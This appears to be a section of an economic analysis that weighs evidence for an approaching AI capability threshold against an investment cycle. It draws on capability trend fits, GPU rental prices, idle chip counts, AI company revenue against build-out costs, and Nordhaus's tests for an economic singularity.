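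British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. The economist Krugman notes that the fall in capital spending pushed Britain into a nasty recession. But over the same five years the length of railway in use more than doubled, and cheap, fast transport later changed where people lived and what businesses could sell. Most of these benefits went to passengers and businesses rather than to the shareholders who had paid for the track.

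### How far the comparison with AI holds

The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble* raises the question of whether the AI boom will leave behind useful infrastructure, as earlier booms did. AI chips lose value much faster than fibre or track. Better equipment at the ends of a fibre made old strands up to 100 times as useful, but owners cannot upgrade an old chip like this. If the computing a dollar buys keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, it will be about 11 times as much after six years, the lifetime that Alphabet assumes for its servers. Anyone who bought a bankrupt company's chips cheaply would have only a few years to profit from them. Buildings and power connections could last for decades, but they account for the smaller part of the spending.

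Because chips age quickly, an AI glut would also be shorter than the fibre glut. Even if all long-distance demand had doubled every year, it would have taken seven years to grow 125-fold and catch up with the fibre. Surplus chips would become uneconomic sooner than that, so companies that survived a slump might have to buy more within a few years. Investors would lose more of what they had spent, but chip makers might recover faster than the makers of optical equipment did.

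The hyperscalers are also much richer than the fibre companies were, though they have begun to borrow heavily. Thompson (2026) calls the AI boom a rare exception among build-outs because revenue has surged along with spending. Both differences make a wave of bankruptcies among the main builders less likely, but smaller cloud companies and AI developers are more exposed.

Demand for AI is easier to measure than internet traffic was. AT&T published data on its traffic while it was a monopoly, but once it had competitors, no carrier knew the total. Outsiders now have token counts and estimates of chip sales, although sellers still choose which token counts to announce. An AI company that cites its growing stock of chips as proof of demand makes the same mistake as UUNET, which confused capacity with traffic.

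An accurate count of use would not show what that use is worth either. At the end of 2000, American mobile phones carried less than a tenth as much data as the internet backbones, by Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate, but the mobile industry earned about twice as much as internet providers. Token counts have the same weakness. If the price per token falls by 65% in a year, a company has to sell almost three times as many tokens to keep its revenue steady.

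The present shortage of AI computing does not rule out a glut like the one in fibre, because internet carriers had a shortage too. Engineers who replied to Odlyzko said traffic growth slowed in 1997 partly because manufacturers could not supply equipment fast enough. Companies then added capacity very quickly in 1997 and 1998, which made the claim about traffic more believable.

People remember these cases because the investments or forecasts failed, so the cases cannot show how likely an AI bust is. In Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025), Odlyzko says that investors both overshoot and undershoot, but that optimism makes overshooting more common. The railway and fibre busts show that investors can be right that a technology will change the economy but badly wrong about the timing and size of their profits. Bankruptcies among AI companies would therefore be weak evidence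 about whether AI was important or close to a capability threshold.

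## Which observations tell the two explanations apart

The most useful evidence is an observation that one explanation predicts and the other does not. Suppose someone puts the chance of a nearby capability threshold at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An observation that is twice as likely with a threshold nearby as without one raises the odds to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance. Even a dramatic observation leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally likely either way.

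Both explanations could be true, so evidence for a threshold is not necessarily evidence against a slump. The table shows what each explanation predicts for five observations.

| Observation | If a threshold is near | If an investment cycle is turning | Seen by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gains in ability | Speed up, even if computing does not | No clear prediction | Sped up in 2024 while growth in new computing slowed | Leans towards a threshold |
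| Chip rental prices | Stay high as better AI makes each chip more valuable | Rise, then fall a long way | Up at least 30% in early 2026, down 9–24% from autumn peaks | Fits both so far |
| Idle chips | Wait for electricity | Wait for customers | Signs of both | Fits both so far |
| AI companies' revenue | Keeps multiplying as abilities grow | Slows before it repays the spending | Up 3.5-fold by August 2026, then slower | Fits both so far |
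| The wider economy | Productivity growth speeds up | Investment rises but productivity growth does not | Heavy investment, with AI revenue about 0.1% of world output | Too early to separate them |

### Ability sped up as growth in new computing slowed

Growth in quarterly additions of computing capacity slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. Over much the same period, progress in measured ability sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 points a year from then to December 2025.

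The index places models on one scale even if they took different tests, by estimating how able each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Both scales put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about 14 months later, at 150.

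To look for a break, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a date chosen by the fit. The data covered 149 models, but only the 17 that set a new record affect the lines. The best fit placed the break at April 8, 2024, with progress 1.85 times as fast afterwards. The 90% interval for this ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. On a standard score that penalises extra fitted parameters, the bent line beat a single straight line by 5.2, an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), or 13.5. It also beat the straight line in 90% of trials with resampled data. The acceleration is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

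METR measures ability differently, by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One such curve is

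p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off. With a horizon of two hours and a k of 0.6, the model would succeed on 70% of half-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of 12 minutes or less.

Progress on METR's time horizon measure sped up by about 40% in October 2024, according to Epoch AI. METR (2026) put the horizon's doubling time since GPT-2 at 196 days. Poleg, who charts METR's results and includes models up to April 2026, puts it at 188 days, which is growth of about 3.8-fold a year. For the period since 2023, Poleg gives a doubling time of 129 days, or about 7.1-fold a year.

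The test can no longer reliably measure the newest models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lower readings can also be very uncertain. In the data that Epoch AI used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. That interval spans three and a half doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent pace.

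The best evidence of a further speed-up in 2026 comes from METR, which assessed Anthropic and found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Google, however, reported steady progress.

### Why the two trends diverged

Yearly gains in ability nearly doubled while growth in computing slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year. If each doubling of computing added the same number of points, the gains would have roughly halved (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 6 = 0.51).

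A lag could explain part of the mismatch. Chips from the 2023 surge took a quarter or two to come into use, and developers then needed months to train and release models on them, so the benefits would have appeared in 2024 and 2025. But growth in the stock of computing later slowed, from about fourfold in 2024 to threefold in 2025. With a one-year lag, gains in 2026 should therefore have been about a fifth smaller than in 2025 (ln 3 ÷ ln 4 = 0.79). Noise could easily hide a change of that size, but a lag cannot explain why Anthropic's progress sped up again.

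Reasoning methods are a better explanation. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and scored how well each predicted the following six months. Progress accelerated on three measures, the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and the index of mathematical ability. On all three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

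OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The method could explain this gap, because Epoch AI's earlier analysis required its two lines to meet, and a jump in scores makes them meet earlier. Suppose scores rose 8 points a year, jumped 3 points in September and then rose 15 points a year. The two lines would meet 3 ÷ (15 − 8) of a year before the jump, or about five months earlier, in April.

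Developers also made several changes at once, including using more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and spending more computing on each answer. Both work best on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, and the three measures that accelerated draw heavily on those subjects. A fourth measure, on which models had only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

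The world total may also be the wrong input to compare with ability. The leading developers had less than half of the world's computing at the end of 2025, and the computing used for their largest training runs grew about fivefold a year throughout, without a surge in 2023 like the one in chip sales. A new training method can also raise ability without any change in the total, although reasoning models still need many chips.

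This is modest evidence for the threshold reading, because ability accelerated while growth in computing slowed. It does not show that each improvement speeds up the next. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split between model types, so the data are consistent with either a single change of method or continuing acceleration.

Evidence from actual work is mixed. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics papers whose authors acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Changing habits of disclosure could explain some of the rise, but are unlikely to explain all of such a large change in four months. In November, however, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models tested on tasks from the organisation's own staff met its standard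 for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the capabilities index. High scores on the index therefore do not yet mean that a model can replace a researcher at a small institute or run a research programme.

### What rental prices reveal

Many companies rent AI chips by the hour, and rental prices react to demand much faster than chip sales do. Rents can rise in a shortage to whatever the keenest customers will pay. They can also fall very far if supply outruns demand, because owners have already paid for their chips and will accept any rent that covers running costs. An H100 and its share of the data centre draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so their electricity would cost only 14 cents an hour at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

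The rent on an old chip normally falls somewhat even when supply and demand match. If new chips offer 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, the old chip's rent has to fall by about a third each year to compete (1 − 1/1.49 = 33%), so even a steady rent is a sign of scarcity.

GPU rents were rising in early 2026. Epoch AI estimated an increase of about 30%, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase for the H100. SemiAnalysis attributed the demand to Anthropic's Claude models, open models and AI companies that had just raised capital. The first two sources of demand come from people using AI, but the third comes from investors' money and would appear in any boom.

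Posted prices were still high in early November. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median prices for three age groups of chips across 75 providers.

| Chips released | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 an hour | $5.45 an hour |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 an hour | $1.60 an hour |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 an hour | $1.06 an hour |

The middle row is the most informative because the price rose over those two years, when normal ageing would have cut it from $1.35 to about 60 cents. The top row is less reliable as a trend because the mix of chips on offer changes and now includes newer, more powerful models.

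Within weeks, prices for some of the most sought-after chips had dropped. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reports figures from Ornn, a price index company that uses completed transactions. The peaks below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Chip | Peak | Late November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $9.95 (November 8) | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | $7.77 (November 11) | $6.53 | 16% |
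| B300 | $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

Normal ageing would lower a price by little more than 1% in two weeks, so ageing alone doesn't explain the H200's fall. SpaceX, which owns the former xAI data centres, had cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what its largest customers paid. The premium that small customers had been paying because chips were scarce had nearly disappeared. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price.

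Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, disputed that prices were falling across the board. He said deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper but some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an obvious interest in high prices, but the claim is plausible because the largest models need many closely linked chips, and a surplus of small, scattered groups would not relieve a shortage of large clusters.

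Other facts suggest something milder than a glut. SpaceX mostly rents out its chips on short contracts and expects many new Nvidia chips in 2027, so it has good reason to find customers for its older ones early. Anthropic may have given up its H200s because it had better chips. At $5 an hour, a chip rented all year would bring in $43,800, while Epoch AI estimates that buying an H100 cost about $25,600 in 2025. The owner also has to pay for servers, buildings and electricity, but rents at that level are far above running costs.

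High rental prices for AI chips in early 2026 fit both explanations, since investment booms often begin with real shortages, as the fibre boom did. A long fall in rental prices would favour the investment-cycle explanation, especially if it spread to large clusters. It would also count somewhat against a threshold, because AI that could do much more useful work should make even old chips worth renting. A few weeks of lower prices just before a new generation of chips arrives are too little evidence to establish either explanation.

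### Idle chips and what they are waiting for

Idle chips can be a sign of shortage or of glut. Chips that are idle because they lack electricity suggest that construction is the limit and that customers will probably use them once the power arrives, while chips that have power but no customers suggest that companies bought too many. Chip rental prices help to tell the two apart, because they stay high in a shortage and fall in a glut.

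According to Epoch AI's figures, 4 to 8 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or about 20 to 40%, were not yet running. Most of this backlog follows from fast growth. If cumulative sales triple each year and every chip takes three months to install, 24% of all chips sold are waiting at any moment (1 − 3^(−1/4)). With a six-month delay, the share is 42%.

By the same arithmetic, the idle share is a misleading warning of a slump. If sales stopped rising, growth in the total would fall from 3-fold to 1.67-fold a year. With the same three-month delay, the idle share would then fall from 24% to 12% just as the boom ended. The share is informative only alongside the length of the delay and the reason for it.

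Average utilisation is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A company that buys enough chips for its busiest hour, when demand is twice the average, uses only half its capacity on average over the day. It could still have to turn customers away at that hour if demand grew slightly.

Reports from late 2026 suggest that the cause of idle servers may be changing from a lack of power to a lack of buyers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks, after years in which the industry had assumed that demand was insatiable. Unsold servers and falling rental rates would be expected early in a glut, but also in the weeks before a new chip generation, as buyers hold off and sellers clear their stock. If the servers remain unsold after Nvidia's Rubin chips are widely available, the wait for new chips will no longer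 explain the oversupply.

### Revenue against the cost of the build-out

OpenAI and Anthropic have earned money faster than almost anyone expected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the two companies' annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
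| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

Combining the two companies' figures avoids mistaking a change in market share for growth, since Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI. Anthropic's figures are somewhat inflated relative to OpenAI's because it counts the full price when customers buy its models through a cloud company, whereas OpenAI counts only the portion it receives.

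Growth was already slowing within 2026. The total reached about $55 billion at the end of March, growing at a rate equivalent to 11-fold a year. It then took about four months to almost double again, a rate of about 7-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, or 4.7-fold a year. You and Bye caution that the dates and amounts are too rough to take such calculations literally.

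One plausible explanation for the surge is that coding agents became good enough for widespread use in late 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern after ChatGPT's release, growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. On this account, AI crosses a series of small thresholds, each followed by a burst of new customers and then a slowdown. Whether revenue keeps multiplying would then depend on how many such thresholds remain and how soon AI reaches them.

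The amount of revenue that the build-out needs depends on how long the equipment lasts. To recover a sum K over n years with a yearly return r, an investor needs

K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

each year. Suppose that 65% of spending goes to servers that last six years and the rest to buildings and power equipment that last 20, and that investors want an 8% return. Each $100 billion of spending then has to bring in $17.6 billion a year, on top of running costs.

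The largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2024 to 2026 comes to about $1.43 trillion. If $100 billion a year of that was ordinary spending, covering the remaining $1.13 trillion takes about $200 billion a year in revenue. The whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye, but that money also has to pay for electricity and staff. Another $1 trillion of AI spending in 2027 would raise the requirement to about $376 billion, so revenue would have to almost double in a year to keep pace. It would easily do so at recent growth rates, but would fall far short if it grew at the rate of a mature technology company, perhaps 20–30% a year.

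This comparison is a little too harsh, because companies also earn money by using AI chips to choose advertisements and social media posts, and the generative AI total leaves out that revenue. It may be too lenient in another way, because the $1.43 trillion excludes heavy spending by smaller cloud companies.

Some AI revenue also comes from other AI companies, so adding up the companies' revenue can count the same money several times. Suppose a customer pays a software start-up $100 for a coding tool, the start-up pays Anthropic $70 for tokens, and Anthropic pays a cloud company $41 for computing. Together the three companies report $211 of revenue, but only $100 came from outside the industry. The $41 is based on Anthropic's ratio of computing costs to revenue in the third quarter.

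Anthropic's customers paid it more than it spent on computing. OpenAI depends more on investors. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Its annualised revenue rose from about $21 billion at the start of the year to just over $40 billion in August, and at that pace it would earn around $37 billion for the year. Investors or lenders would have to supply the other $13 billion and cover all its other costs, yet the cloud companies would record the full $50 billion as sales.

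The estimate of the whole market that You and Bye use removes double counting, so it is a better guide to outside demand than the sum of companies' reports. But it can still include spending by start-ups that buy tokens with their investors' money. If funding ran out, those start-ups would cut back at the same time as the AI developers, and revenue that had looked independent of the boom would fall too.

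Revenue so far fits both explanations. The surge in revenue is evidence that AI became more useful in 2026. You and Bye expect it to keep growing for a while even if the models stop improving, because more people will adopt them. But an investment boom can start with a useful product, and the spending is already based on the assumption that growth will remain far above normal.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

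If AI came close to replacing most human work, the effects would eventually appear in national accounts. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what to look for. He uses "singularity" to mean a point after which computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply.

In Nordhaus's model, everything depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs and products. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes cheaper relative to everything else by a factor p, the ratio of spending on computing to other spending changes by a factor of

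p^(1−σ).

If the price falls by a third (p = 0.67), the ratio falls to 0.82 times its old value when σ is 0.5 and rises to 1.22 times when σ is 1.5. When σ is below 1, cheap computing makes up a shrinking share of the economy, and slowly improving sectors, such as haircuts and nursing, hold growth back. When σ is above 1, computing's share keeps rising until the economy grows almost as fast as computing does. Even then the change can be slow. If a sector starts with 1% of spending and its ratio grows 1.22-fold a year, it takes about 23 years to reach half of all spending.

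Nordhaus's tests follow from this. On the demand side, spending should shift towards products whose prices are falling fast. On the supply side, productivity growth should speed up, owners of capital should receive a growing share of income relative to workers, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Most of the tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be many decades away.

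Nordhaus's data predate the current boom. Investment in computing infrastructure had doubled as a share of American GDP by early 2026, which must raise information technology's share of capital. But the telecoms boom also raised that share, so this test cannot distinguish a threshold from an investment cycle. Faster productivity growth would be much stronger evidence of a threshold, because overbuilding does not cause it.

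The demand-side test can use AI's own prices. Paid token use rose 79% between October and November 2026 while the average price fell 39%, so spending still grew 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). If the lower price caused all of the extra use, each 1% fall in price raised use by about 1.2% (ln 1.79 ÷ −ln 0.61), enough to meet the condition for a singularity. But use was already growing. If it would have risen 15% at unchanged prices, the figure drops to 0.9%, which is too low. One month's data cannot show which explanation is right, but the same calculation over several years, with a good estimate of the underlying growth, would be one of the best available tests.

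AI is still too small for data on the wider economy to clearly favor either explanation. You and Bye put generative AI's revenue at around one-thousandth of world output. If it tripled every year and all of it were new output, it would add 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third. Economists could easily overlook the effect in the first year but could hardly miss it by the third. At that pace the industry would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either its growth slows well before then or the economy changes radically.
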